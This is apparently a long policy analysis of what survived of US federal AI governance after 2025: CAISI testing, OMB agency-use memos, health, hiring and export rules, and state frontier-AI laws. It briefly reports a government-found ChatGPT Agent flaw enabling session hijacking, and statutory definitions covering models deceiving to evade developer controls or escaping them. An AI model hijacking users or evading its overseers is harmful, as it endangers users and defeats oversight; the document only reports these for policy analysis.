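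The technical work had clearly improved since 2024, when a single hacking challenge separated Claude from its nearest rival. CAISI's hacking benchmark alone now had 285 difficult challenges. The published tests also focused on different models. In 2024 the institute reported on American models it had examined before release, including how easily their safeguards failed. The DeepSeek reports used American models for comparison, after their release. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so CAISI could test V4 Pro on rented chips without any agreement with the company. NIST's mid-2026 list includes no pre-release reports on American models after those on Claude and o1.

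CAISI continued to test American systems. In September 2025 OpenAI disclosed that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. An attacker could combine them with a hijacking technique to take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. This is a good example of what government testing can achieve, but the company made the details public.

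### Agreements, money and control in 2026

CAISI kept the two company agreements from 2024, renegotiating them to match Lutnick's directives, and signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (*Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers*, CDO Magazine, June 2026). The new agreements cover testing before and after release. CAISI also agreed to help the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, evaluate AI that federal offices might buy, and to do research with OpenMined, a non-profit.

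Its budget did not grow to match. Congress gave it up to $10 million for 2026, the same ceiling as in 2024. That is about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. The story reports staff departures and calls the office "tiny", but it is unclear how many people now work there.

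CAISI also lacked stable leadership. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

Meanwhile the White House was taking more control of CAISI. Around April, Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage it. In June *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials including Cairncross had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises that story, says CAISI was expected to continue testing models internally and working with other agencies. A week before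 the Journal's report, Trump had signed an order setting up a separate review of frontier models, led largely by security agencies. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios about the reported ban on 30 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). His *CAISI Letter* (2026) praised CAISI as a trusted resource for American developers and credited it with showing the public how Chinese models compared with American ones. This was awkward for the White House because Trump's own Action Plan had given CAISI the task of publishing evaluations of Chinese models. Stopping the reports did not require amending the plan, and they had still not resumed in November.

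By October the office had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which reflects Trump's preference for "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence". That month the administration was planning to move three of the office's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with Commerce. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked staff to report to it informally.

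### Attempts to put it into law

Members of both parties have tried to establish the office by statute. In 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have written the institute into law, and the House Science Committee approved a similar bill, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act. Neither bill reached a vote of its full chamber, and both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

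Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had sponsored the 2024 House bill, sponsored a new one under Trump to establish CAISI in law. The House Science Committee unanimously approved it on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its predecessors had also cleared committee but gone no further. The new bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Obernolte thought the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much CAISI would need. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on the number of technical experts CAISI could hire.

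The unanimous vote suggests that CAISI's existence is no longer a partisan question. But Obernolte was also working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a broader draft that would tie the same provisions to a much more contested measure, the preemption of many state AI laws.

The narrower bill would authorise $20 million, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. The bill's main benefit would be that a Commerce secretary could no longer abolish CAISI by announcement.

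### Whether more than a shell survived

The institute now looks more durable than it did in January 2025. The office outlived the order that prompted it and a change of party in the White House. Its agreements expanded from two companies to five, and its methods improved. Foster's argument that policies last when strong interest groups want them fits well here, because OpenAI asked policymakers to give the office more money and support, according to ABC News. Developers get free expert testing, including help from agencies with classified knowledge, and can leave the arrangement if it becomes a burden.

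Those who think the institute survived in name only can point to CAISI's mission, its leadership and, above all, its silence since June 2026. Some critics worry that officials close to the president could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think moving closer to the White House could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, because CAISI could gain influence inside the government while losing the independence that makes its findings credible to everyone else.

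The evidence suggests that the testing is durable but that the public reporting, which had no legal protection under either president, is not. The institute published its 2024 results because its leaders and the companies were willing, and the White House ended CAISI's reports without changing a law or, as far as is known, issuing a public order. Whether the testing is still good is harder to judge. Five companies have agreed to share their models, but the agreements do not show how many models CAISI has examined since June, how long it had to examine them, or whether any developer changed anything as a result.

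## Rules for the government's own use of AI

Federal agencies use AI to help doctors review colonoscopies, to match faces against databases and to detect invasive bullfrogs. In the 2023 order, Biden told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agencies' spending and management, to set rules for such uses. OMB issued M-24-10, on using AI, in March 2024 and M-24-18, on buying it, in September. Both memoranda stayed in force for ten weeks after Trump revoked the order, until OMB replaced them on 3 April 2025 with M-25-21 and M-25-22, which kept most of the same rules.

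Congress had twice ordered OMB to issue guidance on AI, whereas no statute had required the Commerce Department to keep the AI Safety Institute.

### What Congress had already required

Congress passed the AI in Government Act in December 2020, in the last weeks of Trump's first term. The act gave OMB 270 days to take public comments and then issue guidance on how agencies should use AI, including ways to reduce bias and unintended consequences. Each agency then has 180 days to publish a plan for following the guidance. OMB must update the guidance every two years for a decade, so agencies must publish new plans until 2036.

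In December 2020, Trump signed Executive Order 13960, which set nine principles for government AI and told agencies to inventory their uses of it. Biden never revoked the order. According to *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst 2025), OMB had still issued no guidance by December 2022, more than a year after its deadline, so Congress used the Advancing American AI Act to repeat the instruction to issue it and told OMB to draw on Trump's principles. The act also made the inventories a legal requirement and directed OMB to bring AI contracts into line with its guidance.

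Two of these duties expire soon. The contracts provision lapses in December 2027 and the inventory requirement in early 2028. After that, inventories will depend on Executive Order 13960 alone.

### How M-24-10 worked

Biden's budget director, Shalanda Young, signed the first memo. Young (2024), in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, told every agency to appoint a chief AI officer, publish a yearly inventory and put each use of AI through a sequence of checks:

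1. The agency decided whether the use was "rights-impacting" (affecting civil rights, equal opportunity or access to services) or "safety-impacting" (affecting human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets). A use counted only if the AI's output was "a principal basis" for a decision or action. OMB listed purposes, such as medical diagnosis, that it presumed to qualify.
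2. Before using such a system, the agency had to write an impact assessment, test the system in realistic conditions and have someone outside the development team review the results.
3. While using it, the agency had to monitor it, repeat the human review at least once a year, train the operators and tell the public about it.
4. For rights-impacting uses, the agency also had to look for disparities between demographic groups, consult the people affected, notify anyone the system harmed and offer human review and a way to opt out.

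An agency that had not done all this by 1 December 2024 had to stop using the system. The rules did not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies were exempt from the required practices.

### What the replacement kept and cut

Trump's budget director, Russell Vought, signed the new memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). It merged the two risk categories into one, "high-impact", and gave agencies a new deadline.

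| Provision | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) | Does a statute require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance plans | Every two years until 2036 | The same | Yes |
| Public inventory | Every year | The same | Yes, until about the start of 2028 |
| Chief AI officer | Every agency | The same, at a slightly lower minimum grade in small agencies | No |
| Testing, impact assessment, independent review, monitoring | Required for rights- or safety-impacting uses | Required for high-impact uses | No |
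| Date to comply or stop | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 | No |
| Extensions | Up to a year, from OMB | None | No |
| Waivers | Chief AI officer, in writing, with a public summary | The same | No |
| Small real-world pilots | Covered | Exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them | No |
| Notice to people harmed, and opt-outs | Required for rights-impacting uses | Dropped | No |
| Human review and appeal | Required where practicable | Required "when appropriate" | No |

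The new deadline fell 16 months after the old one, which gave more time to any agency that had missed the first. Vought also made it easier to take a system off the list of risky uses. Young had let only the chief AI officer decide that a listed purpose did not qualify, and only after a documented risk assessment, while Vought lets another official decide this by notifying the chief AI officer in writing. He removed elections and most educational uses from the list. But he added one check, requiring a named official to sign to accept the risk of each high-impact use.

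The largest substantive cut concerned discrimination. Young had told agencies to reduce harmful bias whether or not it was illegal. Friedler and Selbst point out that the words "equity" and "bias" do not appear in Vought's text, which refers only to illegal discrimination. Later that month Trump signed an order rejecting disparate impact, the legal doctrine under which a neutral-looking rule can be unlawful because it burdens one group more than others. That doctrine matters more for algorithms than for most decisions because software can disadvantage a group without using race or sex as an input.

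### Why so much survived

The statutes explain only part of the continuity. They required OMB to have some guidance in force that addressed discrimination, and they required agencies to publish plans and inventories. But Congress had asked OMB only to identify good practices, not to make them compulsory. Vought kept the required tests, the chief AI officers and the rule that agencies must stop using systems that fall short, although he could have made the tests optional and dropped the other two.

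Friedler and Selbst think the government needs such a document to function. OMB has one small technical office, which cannot supervise thousands of systems, and without common instructions each agency would have to decide for itself what a principle such as "accountable" requires. They also attribute the continuity to some of the same officials working on AI policy under both presidents, and to the amount of work it would have taken to redo a memo that had already been through public comment. Friedler helped to write M-24-10 and may be inclined to see its influence in the replacement, but the two texts support the claim.

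The administration presented the change as a break with earlier policy. In the White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia of OMB's technology office said "unnecessary bureaucracy" had slowed agencies' adoption of AI. Yet the policy had begun with Trump's 2020 order, so keeping its structure did him little political harm.

The required practices are still not secure. Both directors wrote that their memos create no rights for the public, so a veteran or job applicant cannot rely on either memo to challenge an agency that skipped its tests. A future director could issue weaker guidance that makes every practice optional and still satisfy Congress.

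### Buying AI

The purchasing memos follow the same pattern. Both are based on the contracts provision of the 2022 act, and both tie contracts to the required practices in the companion memo on use. The OECD reports that M-25-22 added a preference for American products and covers contracts from solicitations issued since 30 September 2025. Agencies must also secure the right to monitor a system's performance and risks after they buy it, according to the law firm Hunton's *OMB issues revised policies on AI use and procurement by federal agencies*.

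In July 2025 Trump's order against "woke AI" told agencies to buy only large language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, an added requirement that Congress had not asked for. In December OMB issued memo M-26-04 on writing those principles into contracts.

### What agencies had done by 2026

Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, excluding those of the Defense Department and intelligence agencies. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the increase at 105%, from 1,757 the year before. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* puts it at nearly 70%, which implies a 2024 total of just over 2,100. The lower rate is more credible because Friedler and Selbst also count more than 2,000 uses in the consolidated 2024 inventory.

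Even 70% overstates the growth. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began listing research projects it had previously left out. Without NASA, the increase is about 50%. But the total also omits much everyday use, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) lets agencies report some common commercial tools separately in consolidated form. An OMB official said more than three quarters of the large agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

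Agencies classed 12% of their 2025 AI uses as high-impact, compared with about 16% they called rights- or safety-impacting in 2024. The share fell, but the number rose from roughly 340 to 430. The Department of Veterans Affairs declared the most, with 174 in development or operation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Department of Health and Human Services listed the most AI uses of any agency but very few high-impact ones, which is odd given its responsibilities.

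The entries vary in quality. The Justice Department described the output of one FBI tool only as "text". Friedler told FedScoop that Veterans Affairs had published less about its safeguards than a year earlier. But poor inventories predate both memos. In December 2023, GAO told 15 agencies to correct theirs.

Agencies then had to meet the April 2026 deadline for the required practices. For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done:

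- Veterans Affairs filled in every compliance field for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to development.
- The Labor Department said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. It listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information.
- NASA said its only high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished.
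- The State Department retired one of its three high-impact uses and gave no information about appeals for the other two.
- Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security had posted no updated inventory. Homeland Security's uses include Mobile Fortify, an app with which agents photograph people and identify them by matching their faces against a database.

The missing updates do not prove that those five departments broke the rules. Vought required agencies to document the practices by the deadline and be ready to show OMB the documentation, and they could do both without publishing anything. Homeland Security had also been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days. But outsiders cannot check what the departments did, and only OMB can enforce the memo.

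Hardly any agency used a waiver. The Energy Department reported one, for a document-search tool at Los Alamos that it did not consider high-impact anyway. Reclassifying a system as not high-impact is more attractive, because it removes all the requirements for high-impact AI, while a waiver lifts only particular ones and must be renewed every year. Around the deadline, Energy reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools and the Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records system. Those changes may well be right, since office assistants are rarely used to make important decisions. Across the government, though, agencies listed 110 uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact but that they had decided were not, often on the grounds that the AI was not a "principal basis" for a decision. Friedler told FedScoop that this wording could serve as a loophole. The same wording was already in Young's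 memo.

The wording also lets one agency narrow the rules for all agencies. Vought's list presumes that AI used to screen job applicants is high-impact. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, advised that tools supporting the evaluation of applicants probably fall outside the category, as FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026) reports. Agencies could then start treating those tools as exempt without OMB amending its own memo.

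Some agencies never set up the governance structures that the memo called for. Vought gave large agencies until July 2025 to convene an AI governance board. More than a year later, the Small Business Administration's inspector general found that the agency still needed a board and better classification of high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). In April the agency had reported no high-impact uses, although OMB's list of such uses includes loan decisions.

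Staff cuts threaten the practices even where agencies accept them. In October 2026 an IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Human oversight is one of the practices required for high-impact uses, and the department must switch off any such system that lacks it.

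## Agency rules and guidance issued under older statutes

OMB's memoranda bind only the government, but agencies that oversee hospitals, employers or exporters have their own statutes. Under Biden, several applied those statutes to AI, some through final rules and others through guidance. Trump's officials set out to undo much of this. They withdrew the guidance on hiring in about a week but took almost two years to repeal a rule on medical algorithms.

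### Labels for medical algorithms

The software that holds patients' records often includes predictive tools, such as sepsis alerts or scores for a patient's risk of returning to hospital soon. In December 2023 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), issued a final rule called HTI-1 that required developers to manage these tools' risks and give users 31 "source attributes" for each tool. ONC later called this set of attributes a "model card". According to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the attributes included who built and funded the tool, which patients it was meant for, what data it was trained on and how well it performed.

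ONC certifies health software under a 2009 statute. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals and doctors need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. ASTP/ONC (2025), as the office was then called, reported that 96% of hospitals and 78% of physicians had certified software in 2021.

ONC's health AI transparency rule stayed in force after Trump revoked Biden's order because it rested on ONC's own statute. JD Supra's *Understanding ONC’s Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework* dates the proposal to April 2023, six months before the order, and the start of compliance to 31 December 2024, 20 days before the revocation. Developers have therefore had to supply the labels almost entirely under the Trump administration, which did not want them.

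ONC proposed the repeal, known as HTI-5, on 29 December 2025. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) reports that ONC proposed dropping 34 of the programme's 60 criteria and revising seven, including the one on decision support. After taking comments, ONC dropped only 14 and kept the basic privacy and security requirements. It still removed the model cards and the risk-management duty completely, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). ONC published the final rule on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. In early December, therefore, developers were still legally required to provide the model cards for about three more weeks.

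ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also considered algorithm safety a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and HHS's nondiscrimination rule. According to Pennic, ONC expects HTI-5's changes together to save $108.1 million a year. If those savings continue forever and are discounted at 7%, they total roughly the advertised $1.55 billion (108.1 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 1,544 million).

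Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of commenters opposed removing the cards. Some answered that the main readers have always been the hospital staff who buy software and check its safety, rather than doctors on a ward. This seems right to me given how hospitals buy software, and the FDA does not review many of the tools.

 The California Department of Justice (2026) also urged HHS to keep the requirement.

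A court applying *State Farm* would ask whether ONC had considered an obvious compromise, such as giving hospitals the information on request without displaying it to clinicians. A hospital that lost the information could plausibly show harm, as could a state that runs hospitals.

### Discrimination through clinical tools

The discrimination rule that ONC relied on comes from section 1557 of the 2010 Affordable Care Act, which forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. HHS proposed new regulations under section 1557 in August 2022 and published the final version in May 2024, including § 92.210 on "patient care decision support tools". The term covers anything a hospital uses to support clinical decisions, even a flowchart for triage, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions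 to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, so a hospital cannot avoid the provision by arguing that its software is not AI.

Hospitals and other covered organisations must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, sex or another protected trait as an input, and to reduce the risk that those tools will discriminate. Until about 2021, laboratories widely used a formula for kidney function that raised the estimate by 16% for Black patients. That made their kidneys look healthier and could delay their placement on a transplant list.

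HHS called this part of the rule one of the "key pillars" of its response to Biden's order, a description that The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections* repeats. But HHS had proposed the rule almost 15 months before Biden signed the order, and the rule's authority came from the 2010 statute. The duties to identify and reduce risks began on 1 May 2025, more than three months after the order was revoked.

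The requirements of § 92.210 still apply. In October 2025, a federal court in *Tennessee v. Kennedy* struck down the regulation's gender identity provisions, but HHS (2026) confirmed that the rest remain in force. HHS does not appear to have proposed repealing § 92.210, and ONC's reliance on the rule in October 2026 would make a repeal awkward.

The duty has nevertheless become harder to enforce. Model cards told hospitals whether a predictive tool used race or sex as an input, and from 28 December hospitals will have to get that information from developers by contract. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* reports that HHS has also removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, the 1964 ban on racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. Section 1557's ban on racial discrimination comes from Title VI, so HHS investigators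 may now be less willing to pursue a tool that disadvantages one racial group without using race as an input. Patients can still sue for intentional discrimination under section 1557 itself, and could do so even if HHS repealed the rule.

### Guidance on hiring and on inventions

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, had published two guidance documents on hiring software before Biden signed his order. The first, from 2022, dealt with disability. The second, from 2023, explained how Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 applies to software that selects applicants. The EEOC advised that an employer could be liable for a tool's results even if another company had designed the tool.

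The 2023 document also explained the four-fifths rule, a rough test from 1978. An employer divides one group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often, and a result below 80% suggests a problem. If software passes 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the ratio is 42 ÷ 60 = 70%, which calls for a closer look. A low ratio does not prove discrimination, because small samples can produce one by chance and an employer can defend a test that the job requires.

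The EEOC took both documents off its website about a week after Trump's inauguration. Employers' legal duties stayed the same, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. Trump issued an order against disparate-impact liability in April 2025, and that September the EEOC moved to close pending complaints that relied on it. Workers can still bring such cases themselves. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed a claim that Workday's screening software disadvantaged applicants over 40 to proceed as a nationwide group action. That claim was brought under a separate age discrimination statute.

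The disparate impact doctrine has proved more durable under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 than under Title VI. Title VII contains the doctrine in its text, so a president can stop federal enforcement but cannot remove the duty. Under Title VI, the doctrine existed only in agency regulations, which the agencies could repeal.

In April 2024, as Biden's order required, the Labor Department issued guidance to federal contractors on using AI in hiring. Much of it applied an anti-discrimination order that Lyndon Johnson signed in 1965. Contractors lost that guidance, and on 21 January 2025 Trump also revoked Johnson's order, which ended their separate duties on race and sex. They remained subject to Title VII, like other employers, and to statutes protecting disabled workers and veterans.

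The patent office took longer to change course. Biden's order had directed it to explain who counts as the inventor when someone uses AI to develop an invention. Its February 2024 guidance required at least one person to have contributed significantly to each claimed invention, and borrowed a test that courts use to decide whether several people are joint inventors. The office replaced that guidance in November 2025. It now treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and uses the joint-inventor test only when more than one person is involved. A single inventor must have formed a definite and complete idea of the invention.

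Neither version could change the Patent Act. A federal appeals court ruled in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that the act allows only human inventors, and that remains the law. Courts also do not have to follow the office's guidance. A company accused of infringement can argue that the patent's named inventor did not really conceive the invention. A court could therefore invalidate a patent years after the office granted it under the easier approach.

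### The AI diffusion rule

The Commerce Department issued the AI diffusion rule, an export rule, in January 2025 under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, not under Biden's order. It was an interim final rule, which has legal force from the start while the agency takes comments. Commerce later abandoned the rule without repealing it.

The rule divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes remained largely cut off. Most other countries faced a national ceiling of 790 million units of "total processing performance" through 2027, although small orders and purchases by approved data-centre operators did not count towards it. A chip's total processing performance is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's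 H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it about 15,800 units, so the ceiling equalled about 50,000 H100s per country.

The rule also required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful models to most destinations. It covered models that developers had not made openly available and had trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the unfinished reporting rule.

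Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule's requirements. Commerce gave up enforcing the rule two days earlier, so most of them never took practical effect. Commerce withdrew a partial repeal in March 2026, and no published repeal appears to have followed. The rule, including its 10^26 threshold, therefore still seems to be formally in force almost 19 months after Commerce announced its end. Commerce continued to enforce the older, separate controls on chip exports to China.

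Commerce could have published a repeal in the same week as its announcement, because the 2018 act exempts export rules from the usual notice and comment. It may have delayed because it wanted a replacement ready first, and companies already had a public promise that the government would not enforce the rule. A later administration could in theory penalise exports that broke the rule while it was not being enforced, but a court would probably accept that promise as a defence.

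Almost nobody could have challenged the decision, because the 2018 act excludes most lawsuits under the Administrative Procedure Act and chipmakers benefited from the change. Commerce has kept its wider export powers, which the administration applied to an Anthropic model in June 2026.

### The national security memorandum

OMB's rules on government AI leave out national security systems. Biden's order called for a separate memorandum to cover them, which he signed in October 2024 as National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25). An accompanying White House framework prohibited certain uses of AI, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or removing human control from a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It also required agencies to test and monitor other high-impact uses.

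NSM-25 was not among the 78 actions Trump revoked on his first day. The review he ordered three days later covered it, but it remained in force for more than 16 months. Parts of it suited the new administration, including its instructions to adopt AI faster and to protect American developers from foreign spies.

Trump ended it with a new memorandum, NSPM-11, which CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* dates to 5 June 2026. Section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which evidently includes the framework. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the White House called NSM-25 outdated and said it had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates".

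NSPM-11 still bars agencies from using AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance, and it keeps commanders accountable for respecting civil liberties. Trump also ordered agencies to make sure that no supplier can disable or alter an AI system the military depends on without the government's approval. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, criticises the memorandum for giving agencies little information on how to protect rights in practice. The criticism is fair of the memorandum itself, but Trump left the details to later documents, one of them classified.

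Officials had 90 days, until 3 September, to write a new policy on AI in national security systems. The policy was to match OMB's civilian rules where appropriate. The old framework stopped applying on 5 June, which left national security agencies with only their own internal policies, the general terms of NSPM-11 and existing law to guide them until the new policy was ready. For civilian agencies, OMB had kept Biden's rules in place until their replacement was ready. It is unclear whether officials met the September deadline.

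Members of the public could not have enforced NSM-25, and section 7(c) of NSPM-11 prevents them from enforcing that memorandum either. Someone the government spies on unlawfully would first have to discover the surveillance, then challenge it under the Constitution or a surveillance statute.

### How long each measure lasted, and who could sue

| Measure | Legal form | Time from 20 January 2025 to its end | Who could have challenged its end |
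|---|---|---|---|
| EEOC guidance on hiring software | Guidance | About 1 week | Practically nobody |
| AI diffusion rule | Interim final rule | 16 weeks to the end of enforcement; apparently never repealed | Practically nobody |
| Patent guidance | Guidance | 10 months | Practically nobody |
| NSM-25 | Presidential memorandum | 16 months | Nobody |
| Model cards for medical algorithms | Final rule | 23 months | Possibly hospitals and states |
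| Duty to check clinical tools for discrimination | Final rule | Still in force | Probably patients, if HHS repealed it |

Legal form explains only some of these differences. Trump could have ended NSM-25 with a signature on his first day, yet it outlasted enforcement of the diffusion rule by more than a year. Even for the model cards, the rulemaking procedure explains only about half of the delay. ONC took 11 months to propose the repeal, and the repeal will take effect a year after that.

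The procedure let opponents object, and ONC kept 20 of the criteria it had proposed to drop. But a chance to comment is weaker protection than a statutory right to sue. A rejected job applicant can sue an employer under Title VII without the EEOC's guidance or support, although the applicant may struggle to find out how the software produced the decision.

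## State laws on frontier AI and the federal attempt to override them

A president can revoke an executive order, and an agency can repeal a rule, but neither can repeal a state law. Between September 2025 and July 2026, the governors of California, New York and Illinois signed laws requiring developers of the largest AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. These laws reuse parts of the 2023 order's approach to developers, including its threshold of 10^26 operations. In December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, but a year later all three remained law.

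### How the threshold reached California

In February 2024, about three months after Biden signed the 2023 order, state senator Scott Wiener introduced a California bill, SB 1047. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes what SB 1047 would have required. Developers would have needed a safety protocol and a way to shut the model down completely before training began. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and outside auditors would have checked their compliance. Operators of computing clusters would have had to assess whether customers intended to train a covered model, much as Biden wanted cloud companies to do with foreign customers. A developer could have been fined up to 10% of the cost of the computing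 power used to train the model for a first offence that caused harm, and up to 30% for later offences.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected to singling out models by size and cost, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also cited the US AI Safety Institute's work on national security risks as an example of the expert-led approach he preferred. Less than four months later, Trump revoked the order that had prompted the institute's creation.

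After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended making companies disclose more, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. The group was lukewarm about compute thresholds and thought that lawmakers, if they used them at all, should use them as an easy first filter. Wiener turned much of this advice into a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after his veto (Office of Governor Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). Wiener dropped the shutdown requirement, the audits and the ban on releasing dangerous models, but kept the threshold, in the exact words of Biden's executive order, of "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations".

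The record gives little support for the idea that California acted because Trump had revoked the federal order. None of SB 53's 16 legislative findings mentions the revocation, though individual members may have raised it in debate. Wiener had started work before the 2024 election was decided, and in the committee's analysis he explains the bill by pointing to the veto and the academics' report. The governors complained more broadly about the lack of any federal law, a complaint that would have been just as valid under Biden. Newsom's signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, refers to "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". According to Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), Illinois Governor JB Pritzker said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had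 been unwilling to.

### What California requires

SB 53 has two tiers, and GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces the text. Anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". It must publish a short report with each new model, covering matters such as its intended uses, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must also:

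- publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and secures unreleased model weights, and then follow it;
- publish summaries of its risk assessments, and of any outside evaluators' part in them, when it releases a model;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Biden's order listed nearly the same dangers when it defined which models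 developers had to report.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. Developers must report the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death or injury. Deception by a model can count even when nobody is hurt, but only if the model uses it to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

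The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own published framework. But these penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a start-up with billions in investment and few sales could train a frontier model, fail to report an incident and face no fine under the act.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It used the same two tests as SB 1047, 10^26 operations and $100 million, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of broad obligations "without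 adequate specificity". She signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026.

The amended RAISE Act follows California's definition of a frontier model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that lawmakers also adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's. It also gave the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write further rules, so New York could tighten the details without new legislation.

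Illinois copied much of both laws but also requires yearly independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). California lawmakers had considered audits starting in 2030 but left them out of the final act.

### Compared with the federal duty

| | Federal duty | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE, as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General models | Over 10^26 operations | The same | The same |
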